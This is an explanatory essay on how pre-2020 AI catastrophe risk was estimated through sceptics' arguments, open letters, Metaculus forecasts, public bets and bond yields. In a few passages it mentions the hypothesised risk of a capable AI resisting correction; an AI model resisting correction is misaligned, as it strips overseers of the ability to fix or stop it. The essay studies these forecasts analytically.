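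Rodney Brooks made his case most fully in *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017). One of his arguments was that people confuse performance with competence. A person who correctly describes a photograph as people playing frisbee in a park can also say roughly how far someone can throw a frisbee and whether one can eat it. A program that produced the same description in 2017 knew none of this, so observers inferred too much from its performance. General models can now answer such questions, so the example is out of date, but Brooks was right that success at one task is weak evidence of ability at another, as with the late forecasts for laundry and Angry Birds.

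Brooks also argued that superintelligent machines would not arrive suddenly in a world otherwise like the present one. People would first live with less capable and less hostile machines and learn to deal with them. This argument depends on early failures resembling later ones. It works well for aircraft, where engineers study each crash. But if, as Russell feared, a capable machine has reasons to resist correction that a weaker one lacks, experience with weaker machines would not include the problem that matters.

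Andrew Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars was partly a judgement about priorities. He considered talk of evil robots a distraction from job losses, which he thought governments and universities should be discussing. In a 2016 article for the *Harvard Business Review*, he wrote that almost all of AI's recent success came from learning to turn one kind of input into one kind of output, such as a recording into a transcript. As a rule of thumb, he thought it could automate mental tasks that take a person less than a second. Planning for superintelligence was premature if AI could do no more than this, so his conclusion depended on the limits of 2016 methods, and researchers could not know how long those limits would last.

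Toby Walsh, who ran the 2017 survey of AI researchers and roboticists, attacked the idea of an intelligence explosion in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). He pointed out that speed is not intelligence, since a dog that thought much faster would still not play chess. (Vinge had made a similar remark about dogs in 1993.) Walsh also argued that a machine could improve itself for ever without becoming very intelligent. If it starts at a level of 1, gains a half in the first round, and gains half as much in each later round as in the one before, its level approaches

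$$1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{8} + \dots = 2$$

and never passes it. This refutes the claim that self-improvement must lead to an explosion. It does not show that an explosion is unlikely, because the result depends on the ratio between one gain and the next, and with a ratio of 1 or more the total has no limit. Nobody had measured that ratio. Walsh accepted that machines might still reach or exceed human ability and change society greatly. He was arguing against one route to danger, and Russell's worry about badly specified objectives does not need that route.

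*Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* (2018), by Seth Baum, considered whether anyone might profit from doubts about superintelligence. Baum thought most of the scepticism so far was honest intellectual debate, but he expected that companies developing AI could come to have a strong financial motive for playing down the danger to avoid regulation, as tobacco companies had done with smoking. They would only need to keep the question open, not prove that AI was safe. This would be easy because the subject was so uncertain and they could quote so many sincere sceptics.

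Baum's paper draws mainly on other industries to warn about what could happen. It gives no reason to reject the arguments of Brooks, Ng or Walsh, since a company can repeat a good argument for bad reasons. Organisations that raise money to prevent a catastrophe, including the institute that Baum ran, also have a motive to make it sound likely.

### What the signatories agreed to

A paper gives a few authors' views in detail, while a collective statement shows that many people accepted the same wording. Drafters usually have to weaken that wording to get enough signatures. Because a statement records only the people who signed it, the number of signatures doesn't show how many others read it and disagreed.

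In 2008 and 2009 the AAAI convened a panel on long-term AI futures. Its chairs, Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, reported in August 2009 that the members were generally sceptical about an intelligence explosion and about any large-scale loss of control. The panel suggested explaining to the public why scientists were comfortable. It also wanted more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems, and some members wanted a clearer definition of "intelligence explosion". The chairs did not publish a vote or any probabilities, so we don't know how many members dissented or how unlikely the members thought these outcomes were.

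In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter titled *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. Thousands of people eventually signed it, agreeing that AI was making steady progress, that its benefits could be huge, and that researchers should do more to make it robust and beneficial. The letter's central demand was that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

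The 2015 open letter called for research to make AI robust and beneficial, an aim few engineers would oppose. It does not mention extinction, give a date for advanced AI or propose any limit on research. An attached document discusses superintelligence, but also employment, law, privacy and computer security, and a person could sign because of any of these. Horvitz and Selman signed six years after reporting their panel's scepticism, and could do so without changing their minds. Yann LeCun also signed, although he rejected Russell's argument about self-preservation. The letter is good evidence that work on AI safety had become respectable among leading researchers, but not that they expected a disaster.

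The 23 Asilomar principles of January 2017 dealt with advanced AI much more directly. The institute drew them up with participants at a conference in California and kept only those with at least 90 per cent support. More than a thousand AI and robotics researchers later signed them. Some principles concern research funding, privacy and an arms race in autonomous weapons. One advises against strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI's abilities, because there is no consensus on them. Another calls for strict safety and control measures for systems that can rapidly improve or copy themselves. The text does not specify the measures or who should enforce them.

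One principle mentions existential risks and calls for efforts to plan for and reduce them "commensurate with their expected impact". Expected impact is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. Because the principles do not give the probability of extinction from AI, people who put it at 5 per cent and people who put it at zero could both sign in good faith, although the first group was committing to an enormous effort and the second to none.

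## Prediction markets, forecasting sites and public bets

Before 2020, hardly anyone bet on an AI catastrophe, and the few bets that people made are hard to interpret as probabilities. Betting prices might otherwise have given more careful probabilities than surveys, because bettors lose money when they are wrong, while people who write papers or sign letters about AI risk rarely do.

### How a price becomes a probability

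In *Idea Futures*, the economist Robin Hanson proposed coupons that pay 1 dollar if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. If a coupon on a person landing on Mars by 2020 sells for 23 cents, traders as a group treat the landing as about 23 per cent likely.

This works because anyone who disagrees with the price can expect to profit by trading. A trader who puts the chance at 40 per cent expects the coupon to pay 40 cents on average, so she buys at 23 cents, which pushes the price up. Someone who puts it at 10 per cent sells. The price settles where the money on the two sides balances, so people who are rich or confident have more influence on it.

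A bank sells the coupons in pairs. For 1 dollar, a customer gets one coupon that pays if the event happens and another that pays if it does not. Exactly one of them will pay, so the bank takes no risk.

### Extinction and eighty-year waits

Prediction markets cannot measure the risk of human extinction. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Prediction Markets* points out that they cannot reward a correct prediction of an event that prevents the payout. A contract that pays 1 dollar if humanity dies out is worthless to everyone, however likely extinction is. A contract that pays 1 dollar if humanity survives pays in every future in which anyone is alive to spend the money, so it would sell for a full dollar, ignoring interest. These prices would imply that the risk was zero, even if every trader privately put it at 40 per cent.

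A contract on a smaller disaster partly avoids this problem. If a catastrophe killed one person in ten, most winners could still collect, provided the exchange and the currency also survived.

Even then, the winners might have to wait most of a century. If *p* is the chance of the event, *r* the yearly interest rate and *T* the number of years until payment, a contract that pays 1 dollar is worth

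$$V = \frac{p}{(1+r)^T}$$

today. For a 5 per cent chance, 3 per cent interest and 80 years, that is

$$V = \frac{0.05}{1.03^{80}} \approx \frac{0.05}{10.64} \approx 0.0047$$

or just under half a cent, even if the contract is certain to pay when due. A trader convinced that the true risk was 10 per cent would value it at just under 1 cent. She would have to research the end of the world for an expected gain of half a cent per contract.

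The bank would have trouble selling any coupons, because a pair that is certain to pay 1 dollar in 80 years is worth only about 9 cents now, and nobody would pay the bank a dollar for it.

Hanson proposed dealing with the delay by having the bank invest the stakes and pay the winner the return as well as the original dollar. The return cancels the discount for waiting, so a contract on a 5 per cent risk is worth 5 cents again. Traders can also sell before the verdict. In a story Hanson made up to illustrate this, a physicist bets on his own disputed theory and sells his coupons at 98 cents once most people accept it, years before the judges are due to rule. A well-designed contract can therefore mostly solve the problem of long waits, though a winner still could not spend the money if everyone were dead.

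### Small markets and a wager on the Turing test

The Foresight Institute, a non-profit group interested in nanotechnology and other future technologies, tried Hanson's scheme with real money at its members' meeting in 1999. According to the Foresight Institute's *Idea Futures Activity at the 2000 Senior Associates Gathering* (2000), participants added 1,300 dollars the following year, and the organisers put the stakes in a fund that tracked the American stock market. Several claims bore on advanced AI:

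| Claim | Range of prices in 2000 |
|---|---|
| The first intelligence in a computer will be an "upload", copied from a particular brain | 52–55% |
| An upload will happen before 2030 | 20–60% |
| World economic output will double between 2025 and 2030 | 25–50% |

The lower number is the most that any buyer offered, and the upper number is the least that any seller would accept. A range of 20 to 60 per cent therefore gives very little information. The range for the economic claim had widened from 30–38 per cent a year earlier. The institute took this as a sign that participants were less certain, but it could equally mean that fewer of them had posted offers.

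One person could also move these prices a lot. At the 2000 meeting, a participant who was sure that someone would soon win a nanotechnology prize bought every coupon offered below 90 cents, and others then bid the price back down. None of the three claims is about danger. A doubling of world output in five years, for example, could precede either general prosperity or a disaster.

No real-money market on an AI catastrophe appears to have existed before 2020. An obscure contract on one of the larger exchanges, such as Intrade, is hard to rule out, but the price in so thin a market would be weak evidence. The Foresight Exchange, which Hanson lists among web games, used play money. The law was one obstacle, and Hanson noted that anti-gambling rules made his own sample coupons void. In February 2021, Kalshi was still preparing to open what it called the first regulated American exchange dedicated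 to contracts on future events, according to *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021), on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten.

The best-known public bet on AI from these years is about a timeline. In *Bet 1* (2002), a 20,000-dollar bet, the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor wagered against the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In the test, judges communicate with the machine and a person by text alone. The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, agreed to administer the bet as the first in a planned series. Under the rules in *A wager on the Turing test* (2002), on the site Writings by Ray Kurzweil, the money goes to a charity the winner chooses.

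If Kurzweil and Kapor put up equal shares, the terms show only that each thought he would probably win. Kurzweil could have accepted them whether he put his chance of winning at 51 per cent or 99 per cent. The bet did not cover whether a machine that passed the test would be dangerous. In May 2020 the forecasting site Metaculus opened a question on the outcome, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), and by September 2025 its users gave Kurzweil's side an 85 per cent chance.

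### Metaculus and AlphaGo

Metaculus, which opened in 2015, did more than any market to collect forecasts about AI before 2020. Its users enter probabilities, revise them as often as they like, and earn points when a question resolves. The site shows a "community prediction" that combines the users' answers, and calculates a "Metaculus prediction" that gives more weight to people who have forecast well. Users stake no money, so they can forecast events as distant as 2100 without tying up their savings, but they risk only their standing if they are careless.

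On an early short-term question about AI, the users gave a 30 per cent chance that a program would beat a professional at the board game Go, according to Astral Codex Ten. When DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, a professional of middling strength, the forecast jumped to 90 per cent. It stayed below 100 because some users doubted that the match was official enough to count. The users then thought it moderately likely that AlphaGo would also beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, which it did in March 2016.

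The forecast rose from 30 to 90 per cent, a 21-fold change in the odds, because of a single piece of news. One result is not enough to show that 30 per cent was a bad forecast. But DeepMind had played the match in October 2015 and kept the result quiet until January, so anyone who entered 30 per cent during those months was estimating the chance of something it had already done. Outside forecasters could react quickly to public news about AI, but they could not see work that laboratories kept secret.

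### The Ragnarök questions

In October 2018 a Metaculus user began a series of questions about global catastrophes, named after Ragnarök. Its definitions are much more exact than the surveys' "extremely bad". According to *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, the series defines a catastrophe as a fall in the human population of at least 10 per cent within five years, and near-extinction as such a fall followed by a total loss of at least 95 per cent within 25 years.

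The series does not ask directly for the chance that AI will nearly wipe out humanity. It asks whether any catastrophe will happen by 2100, then whether AI will be the cause if one does. A further question, *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019), asks whether an AI catastrophe would kill 95 per cent or more. The answers have to be multiplied:

$$P(\text{near-extinction from AI}) = P(C) \times P(\text{AI} \mid C) \times P(95\% \mid \text{AI catastrophe})$$

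where *C* is any catastrophe by 2100. If users put the three at 20, 25 and 50 per cent, the chance of an AI catastrophe is 5 per cent and the chance of near-extinction from AI is 2.5 per cent.

Splitting the problem into separate questions makes people consider each step, but different people answered each question. Multiplying one group's answer by another's can produce a number that nobody in either group believes. Users also have less reason to answer the later questions carefully, because nobody can score an answer about the cause of a catastrophe unless one happens.

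Copies of the AI forecasts from 2018 and 2019 are hard to find. The estimates for June 2022, which use the weighted Metaculus prediction, at least show how the users distinguished AI from other dangers:

| Cause | Catastrophe by 2100 | Near-extinction by 2100 | Share of catastrophes that become near-extinctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 3.06% | 1.56% | 51% |
| Biotechnology | 2.21% | 0.07% | 3% |
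| Nuclear war | 1.87% | 0.06% | 3% |

(The last column is the second figure divided by the first.) Users thought an AI catastrophe only somewhat more likely than a biological or nuclear one, but much more likely to leave almost nobody alive, which they expected in about half of cases. This fits the older worry about losing control of a machine that resists correction, which would have no reason to stop after killing one person in ten. By September 2025, however, the community gave only a 30 per cent chance that an AI catastrophe would kill at least 95 per cent of people.

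### Points that nobody will collect

An older Metaculus question asks whether humanity will be extinct by 2100 from any cause. On 3 July 2019 the median answer was 1 per cent and the mean was 8 per cent, according to a database that Michael Aird compiled in 2020. The upper half of the users must therefore have averaged at least 15 per cent. As in the researchers' survey that autumn, a minority was more worried than the median suggests.

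Extinction from AI cannot be more likely than extinction from all causes, so the median user's estimate for AI alone should have been 1 per cent or lower. The survey medians for an "extremely bad" outcome were 5 per cent in 2016 and 2 per cent in 2019. But the surveys set no deadline and allowed for outcomes other than extinction, which could explain much of the difference. Aird's database shows that the median participant at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 19 per cent overall and 5 per cent from superintelligent AI. People who attend such a conference are presumably more worried than most.

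The Metaculus figure could be too low because extinction spoils points as well as payouts. Take the Brier score, the squared gap between forecast and outcome. A user who believes the risk is *p* and enters *q* expects a penalty of

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2$$

The expected penalty is smallest when the forecast *q* equals the user's actual belief *p*, so users normally do best by reporting what they believe. But the first term, $p(1-q)^2$, applies only if humanity is extinct, when no one will be alive to see the score. Only $(1-p)q^2$ then matters to the user, and it is smallest when *q* is zero, whatever the user believes.

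One Metaculus user recommended this strategy, partly as a joke, and a commenter on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* worried that others had taken it seriously. Another commenter replied that hardly anyone could gain from it. The points would matter in 2100 only if the user were still alive, Metaculus still existed and the user still cared, and the commenter put the chance of all three at about 1 in 10,000.

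The reply is convincing, but it also means the points give people almost no reason to be accurate. On questions about 2100, Metaculus works much like an opinion survey of people who enjoy forecasting. Its weighting by track record might still help if skill at predicting next year's events carries over to predictions that far ahead. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, a review from July 2025, notes that there is no good evidence on whether it does. The review also found no combined forecast of existential risk that looked reliable, on Metaculus or elsewhere.

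### A forecast about a forecast

In August 2019 Metaculus also asked users when the odds of an AI catastrophe by 2100, as implied by the community prediction, would halve or double from their value on 21 August (Metaculus, 2019). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. From a probability of 5 per cent, doubling the odds gives a probability of 9.5 per cent and halving them gives 2.6 per cent.

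Only 26 people answered. Their median date was November 2022, and they gave a 25 per cent chance of the change coming before 10 September 2020. The question resolved on 1 March 2020, about six months after it opened, so the estimate was much less stable than its forecasters expected.

Metaculus lists the date but neither the starting value nor the direction of the change. Theory offers a weak hint. If a forecast already reflects everything its users know, its expected future value should equal its present one. For a small probability *p* that will either double or halve, the chance *x* of doubling then satisfies

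$$x \times 2p + (1-x) \times \tfrac{p}{2} = p, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x = \tfrac{1}{3}$$

The figure was therefore twice as likely to fall as to rise, on the generous assumption that a small group of hobbyists updates its forecasts this carefully. A few newcomers with strong opinions could have moved it either way.

The change may have come from worry about the new coronavirus, which was spreading around the world in the weeks before the question resolved, rather than from new views about AI. The chance of an AI catastrophe is the chance of any catastrophe multiplied by the share due to AI, so it would have risen if users became more worried about catastrophes in general and left the AI share alone. Whatever the cause, a number that could halve or double in six months is a poor basis for fine comparisons with the surveys, and the figures from 2022 can't be used in place of those from 2019.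 The odds of an AI catastrophe doubled again between June 2022 and September 2023, and ChatGPT's release during that period is a likely cause.

### Paying the pessimist first

A pessimist can benefit from a bet on extinction if it follows the principle Caplan gives in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*: "The optimist prepays the pessimist." The pessimist can spend the money while the world lasts, and pays back more if the world survives.

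The economist Bryan Caplan made a public bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute and one of the most prominent people warning about AI (Caplan 2017). Caplan paid him 100 dollars in January 2017, and Yudkowsky must pay back 200 dollars, adjusted for inflation, unless AI that nobody controls has ended the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface. He would therefore win even after a disaster that killed nine people in ten, which would count as a catastrophe on Metaculus.

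Without interest, the calculation is simple. Caplan gives up 100 dollars for a chance of 1 − *p* of receiving 200, where *p* is the probability of doom by 2030. He breaks even when *p* is 50 per cent. But 200 dollars in 13 years is worth less than 200 dollars now. If someone discounts future money at a real rate of *r* a year, meaning a rate after inflation, the break-even point satisfies

$$100 = \frac{200(1-p)}{(1+r)^{13}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 1 - \frac{(1+r)^{13}}{2}$$

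| Real discount rate per year | Break-even probability of doom by 2030 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 4% | 17% |
| 5.5% | About 0% |

Money invested at 5.5 per cent a year doubles in 13 years, and Caplan described the bet as mainly a wager that real interest rates would stay below that level. His fellow economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how it differed from any other loan, apart from the publicity.

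Sumner's objection is strong, because the two men could have agreed exactly about the risk and still both gained from the bet. Suppose each put the chance of doom at 10 per cent. If Caplan discounted the future at 1 per cent a year, he would accept the bet at any risk below 43 per cent. If Yudkowsky would otherwise have borrowed at 6 per cent, he would come out ahead even if he were certain the world would survive.

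The table also assumes that Caplan would otherwise have spent the 100 dollars immediately. If he would have saved it until 2030, the probability of doom does not affect which choice is better, because extinction would make his savings as worthless as Yudkowsky's debt. The better choice is then whichever pays more if everyone lives. Economists who use bond yields to measure fear of catastrophe also have to account for this choice between spending and saving. Other commenters pointed out that Yudkowsky might default, or that both men might forget the bet.

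Yudkowsky warned in a comment that the bet did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance". In 2016 he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each, including one that AlphaGo would not beat Lee Sedol, while Caplan had never lost a public bet. Yudkowsky wanted to take advantage of that record by having Caplan bet on humanity's survival. The most famous bet on AI extinction therefore began partly as a joke, and the stakes were small for both men.

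A less famous bet comes closer to measuring the danger itself. A commenter called "entirelyuseless" wrote that he had paid Yudkowsky 10 dollars in 2008 in exchange for 1,000 dollars, adjusted for inflation, if someone built an unaligned superintelligence and the world survived it. Ignoring interest, the commenter would break even on average if the chance of both happening was 1 per cent. Someone who thought such a machine 50 per cent likely would want Yudkowsky's side only if they put the chance of surviving it below 2 per cent. Yudkowsky's side would also appeal to someone who did not fear the machine but thought it almost impossible to build.

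Caplan later wrote that nobody else had tried to make the same bet with him until Greg Colburn, who accepted $250 in exchange for repaying $500 in 2030. Colburn had less time than Yudkowsky before he would have to repay double, so he was paying a higher yearly interest rate. That makes his bet slightly better evidence of sincere pessimism, at least if he did not need the cash.

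## Interest rates and share prices

Caplan's bet with Yudkowsky was in effect a loan that the borrower repays only if the world survives. Governments borrow on similar terms, since nobody will collect on a 30-year bond if humanity dies out in year 20. The sums are large enough to give investors a reason to think ahead. If investors had expected AI to end the world, or to make everyone rich, they should have demanded more interest. Economists published this test only in 2023, so anyone who applies it to earlier prices is using a method that investors at the time had probably never heard of.

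### Why extinction and plenty both raise interest rates

Suppose a woman is considering lending 100 dollars for a year. There is no inflation, so the real interest rate is the interest she charges. The amount she wants back depends on how patient she is, whether she expects to be alive in a year, and how rich she expects to be then.

If a lender wants 101 dollars in a year for 100 dollars today, just to make up for the wait, her time preference is 1 per cent a year. Now suppose she doesn't mind waiting but sees a 10 per cent chance that humanity will die out within the year. A promise of 100 dollars is then worth only 90 to her, so she needs about 111 dollars, because 0.9 × 111 is about 100.

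Expecting to be richer has the same effect, because an extra dollar matters less to a rich person than to a poor one. Economists describe how much less with a number, θ, which measures a person's aversion to uneven consumption. When θ is 1, doubling her spending halves the value of an extra dollar. If she expects to spend 30 per cent more next year, 130 dollars then will be worth as much to her as 100 dollars today.

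She is indifferent about lending when the satisfaction she gives up now equals the satisfaction she expects from the repayment:

$$c_0^{-\theta} = \frac{1-h}{1+\rho}\,(1+r)\,c_1^{-\theta}$$

Here $c_0$ and $c_1$ are her spending this year and next, ρ is her time preference, *h* is the chance of extinction during the year and *r* is the real interest rate. If her spending grows at a rate *g*, then for small numbers the condition simplifies to

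$$r \approx \rho + h + \theta g$$

The real interest rate is the sum of time preference, the extinction hazard, and growth multiplied by aversion to uneven consumption. When many people want to spend sooner, more want to borrow and fewer want to lend, so interest rates rise until borrowing and lending match.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used this equation, the Ramsey rule, to work out what investors believe about advanced AI. They made the argument in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, then expanded it into a draft academic paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). With θ at 1 and time preference at 1 per cent, growth of 2 per cent a year gives a real rate of 3 per cent. Growth of 30 per cent, their benchmark for an economy transformed by AI that does what people want, gives a real rate of 31 per cent. Real rates in the data they used for the post had never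 gone above 5 per cent.

The simple equation leaves out uncertainty. If growth has variance *v*, the draft paper subtracts $\tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2 v$ from the real rate, because people who fear a bad year save more. With θ at 2, an extra percentage point of expected growth adds 2 points to the rate, but uncertainty with a standard deviation of 10 points subtracts 2 points. Someone who expected AI to raise incomes on average, but could also imagine it ruining her, might lend more.

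High real rates could mean that investors either feared advanced AI or had high hopes for it. In *Pricing Transformative AI*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) call the two extremes "doom" and "bliss", and show that beliefs about them have identical effects on asset prices, because extra money has no value to people who are dead or already have everything. Expecting a disaster that leaves people alive but poor has the opposite effect, because people want savings to prepare for it, which lowers the return on safe bonds. The surveys' "extremely bad" outcome could include such disasters, so some of the researchers' worries might have lowered yields if investors had shared them.

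### Long-dated yields before 2020

Inflation-linked bonds are the most direct measure of real interest rates, because their payments rise with prices. The United States began selling them in 1997. The table gives approximate real yields on long-dated bonds, based on US Treasury and Bank of England data.

| | End of 2010 | End of 2015 | End of 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 30 years | 1.5 to 2% | 1 to 1.5% | About 0.5% |
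| United Kingdom, 20 years | 0.5 to 1% | −1 to −0.5% | About −2% |

An investor who lends for 20 years at −2 per cent a year gets back only about two-thirds of the purchasing power she lent. The true loss was smaller, because British bonds compensate investors for inflation using an index that usually rises faster than the main measure of consumer prices. People who expected to be dead or very rich by 2039 would not have accepted such terms.

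Yields fell throughout the 2010s, when Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol and the large laboratories set up safety teams. If investors had become more convinced that AI would transform the world, that alone should have pushed yields up.

But many other things were pushing interest rates down. Chow and colleagues list slower population growth, longer retirements and ageing populations, which change how much people save, and note that international capital markets may have become more integrated. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) cite many studies of the decline, most of them unconnected with AI. Central banks also bought huge amounts of government bonds after the 2008 financial crisis, and British pension funds competed for inflation-linked bonds to match the pensions they had promised. If a growing belief in advanced AI had added half a percentage point to American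 yields, the effect would not have been visible in a decade when other forces lowered them by more than a point.

### From survey answers to basis points

To see how much of the researchers' worry could have shown up in yields, one can convert their answers into a yearly hazard. The figures here are simple arithmetic and assume that the hazard is the same every year. If *P* is the chance of an event within *T* years, the hazard is

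$$h = \frac{-\ln(1-P)}{T}$$

A 5 per cent chance of extinction over 80 years gives an annual risk of 0.051/80, or about 0.06 per cent. By the Ramsey rule, that adds about 6 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) to real yields. The 5 per cent is the median answer from the 2016 survey, and the 18 per cent in the table is the pooled mean from Müller and Bostrom's poll. Neither question set a deadline, so the 80 years are also an assumption.

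| What investors believe | Hazard per year | Added to real yields |
|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of extinction within 80 years | 0.06% | 6 basis points |
| 18% chance of extinction within 80 years | 0.25% | 25 basis points |
| 50% chance of HLMI within 45 years | 1.5% | Up to 1.5 points |
| 50% chance of HLMI within 10 years | 6.9% | Up to 6.9 points |
| 50% chance of HLMI within 5 years | 13.9% | Up to 13.9 points |

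Long-term yields often move by 6 basis points in a day. Even the 25 basis points implied by the most alarming pooled survey figure would be impossible to distinguish from other influences on yields over a decade.

The rows for HLMI show upper limits because they are based on the assumption that money loses nearly all its value once HLMI arrives, because everyone is either dead or rich. With growth of 30 per cent a year and θ at 1, an extra dollar would be worth only 7 per cent as much after ten years, so the assumption is reasonable if HLMI causes an economic explosion, but too strong if it changes the economy more gradually. If money lost half its value instead, a 50 per cent chance of HLMI within 45 years would add about 0.7 points to the yield on a 30-year bond.

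A fuller model by Chow and colleagues gives similar results. In their forum post, a 50 per cent chance of transformative AI within ten years adds 6.5 percentage points to 30-year real rates, and a 50 per cent chance within five years adds 13. With fairly short timelines, based on the researcher Ajeya Cotra's forecast of a 45 per cent chance of such AI by 2043, the model's 30-year rate was 5.8 per cent if AI was certain to be safe and 6.3 per cent if it was certain to cause extinction. Since the level of danger moved the rate by only half a point, while shorter timelines could move it by many points, bond yields are a much better test of when investors expect transformative AI than of how dangerous they think it will be.

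Interest rates are still a rough test. With no prospect of transformative AI, the model gives a real rate of 2.8 per cent, but the actual 30-year American rate was 1.6 per cent at the end of 2022. Chow and colleagues attribute the gap to the model's simplicity and focus on changes rather than levels. But the 1.2-point error is nearly as large as the 1.5 points that the researchers' median timeline could add at most.

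Investors could therefore still have agreed with the researchers, despite low yields at the end of 2019. If their expectations of AI were adding the full 1.5 points to the American yield of about 0.5 per cent, the yield without AI would have been about −1 per cent, which is low but higher than British yields were. Low yields are harder to reconcile with a 50 per cent chance of HLMI within ten years, because the yield without AI would have had to be around −6 per cent. If the theory is right, investors as a group did not expect advanced AI in the 2020s.

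### Growth, illness and the fear of nuclear war

All this depends on the theory that people save less when they expect to become richer or die soon. Chow and colleagues tested the part about growth. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real yields tended to be followed by faster growth over the next ten to twenty years. This is suggestive, but the periods overlap and the four economies tend to grow together, so the data contain far fewer independent cases than the number of points on the graphs.

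They then used professional forecasts of growth and inflation for 89 countries, though not every country had all the data. Real rates on inflation-linked bonds were about 0.6 points higher for each extra point of expected growth. For ordinary bonds, whose real rates they calculated by subtracting forecast inflation, the figure was about 0.2. When they compared changes over time instead, which removes fixed differences between countries, the estimates ranged from 0.2 to 1 and averaged 0.53.

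If θ is 0.53, a jump in growth from 2 to 30 per cent would raise real rates by about 15 points, compared with 28 if θ were 1. A rise of 15 points would still be unmistakable. However, expected growth in the sample countries was only a few per cent, and changes in it explained at most a tenth of the changes in real rates. The test supports the direction of the effect but does not show that its size would stay the same if growth became much faster.

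Evidence on extinction risk is even scarcer, because nobody has measured how that risk changed from year to year. Chow and colleagues instead use studies of people whose own life expectancy changed. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which causes death at around 60, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support the idea that people invest less in a future they do not expect to see. The response to extinction risk could be stronger, because a person with a fatal disease may still save for her children, while someone who expects everyone to die has nobody to save for. It could also be weaker, because a medical diagnosis is much harder to dismiss than a philosophical argument about extinction.

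Studies of nuclear fear are more relevant to the question because everyone shared the danger. Several by the economist Joel Slemrod and the political scientist Bruce Russett compared saving with people's estimates of the risk of nuclear war. Chow and colleagues report the results inconsistently. According to their forum post, people who thought nuclear conflict more likely saved less. Their draft paper reports the opposite result for Americans, and links higher perceived risk to lower saving only in a comparison of 19 rich countries.

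The forum post is probably right, because Russett and Slemrod's 1993 article, which used a survey of 431 Americans, is titled "Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings". The slip may come from the Doomsday Clock, which Slemrod also used. More minutes to midnight mean less danger, so when saving rises with the minutes, it falls as fear grows.

Even once its direction is settled, the link between fear of nuclear war and saving is only a correlation, and tense years in the Cold War differed from calm ones in many other ways. Most people would survive some nuclear wars, and in theory, people should save more if they expect a disaster they can survive. If fear reduced saving anyway, people may have thought no one would survive a nuclear war, or they may have seen less point in planning.

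### Long timelines or a market mistake

Chow and colleagues interpret low real yields in two ways. Investors may be right that transformative AI is a long way off, in which case people who expect it sooner should reconsider, or they may be badly wrong, in which case anyone who knows better can make a lot of money.

They lean towards the first reading because a large, obvious mistake should not last in a market where many investors are looking for one. When interest rates rise, the price of a bond falls by roughly its duration (the average wait for its payments) multiplied by the change in rates. Chow and colleagues estimated that a 3-point rise in long-term rates would cut the value of privately held US government bonds by about 1 trillion dollars. By the same rule, a fund of inflation-linked bonds with a duration of 20 years would lose 60 per cent from the same rise, or about 45 per cent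 by a more exact calculation. Investors who expected the rise could profit by betting against the bonds.

The argument is weaker for the years before 2020 than for 2022, because it assumes that enough investors had considered the question. One commenter on the forum post did not believe that the people who set bond prices had assigned any probability to transformative AI. On this view, prices could not reflect a possibility that no trader had considered. Others replied that the arguments were public, that AI was among the most hyped industries in the world, and that many employees of Jane Street, a large trading firm, read the forum LessWrong. Someone else pointed out that Jane Street does not make years-long bets on interest rates.

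Much of the reply depends on how visible AI had become by 2022. In 2012, when Müller and Bostrom began their poll, very few bond traders can have thought carefully about machine superintelligence. Low yields then are good evidence that investors were not worried, but almost no evidence about whether they would have been worried if they had looked into it.

The commenters also argued about COVID-19 as a test of how quickly share prices reflect unusual dangers. American share prices began to crash on 20 February 2020. One commenter said her household had been discussing what to stock up on two weeks earlier, and she thought the market had clearly reacted more slowly than the people around her. Another replied that in a forecasting tournament in mid-January, only one participant had thought the virus more likely than not to kill 10,000 people. The market was at most a few weeks late. However,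 investors knew what a pandemic was and could watch the virus spread from country to country, while an investor wondering about superintelligence in 2015 had nothing like daily case counts to follow.

### Being right and losing money

Investors who did expect advanced AI might still not have moved prices. Anyone who bet on rising American yields at the end of 2010 would have lost money over the next nine years, because yields fell by more than a percentage point. That fall would have raised the price of bonds with a duration of 20 years by over 20 per cent. Few clients leave their money with a manager who loses that much while waiting for advanced AI, which researchers expect in the 2050s. The researcher Paul Christiano has written publicly about betting against 30-year government bonds because of AI, but one person's savings are too small to move the market.

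The bet also fails if AI kills everyone before other investors notice the risk, the same payout problem as in prediction markets. Chow and colleagues reply that this requires a sudden catastrophe that investors completely fail to foresee, and that a pessimist can gain by borrowing even if prices never move. Suppose she thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of extinction next year and can borrow 10 dollars at no interest. She spends the money now and expects to repay only 5 dollars. She should keep borrowing until the interest rate reaches 100 per cent.

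The reply is correct in theory, but it shows less about actual prices. A household cannot borrow for 30 years at the rate the US government pays, and banks want collateral. Anyone who borrows and spends because they expect the world to end must still repay the loan if it doesn't. The main option for pessimists is to save less, and a few thousand people emptying their retirement accounts would have no detectable effect on a market worth trillions.

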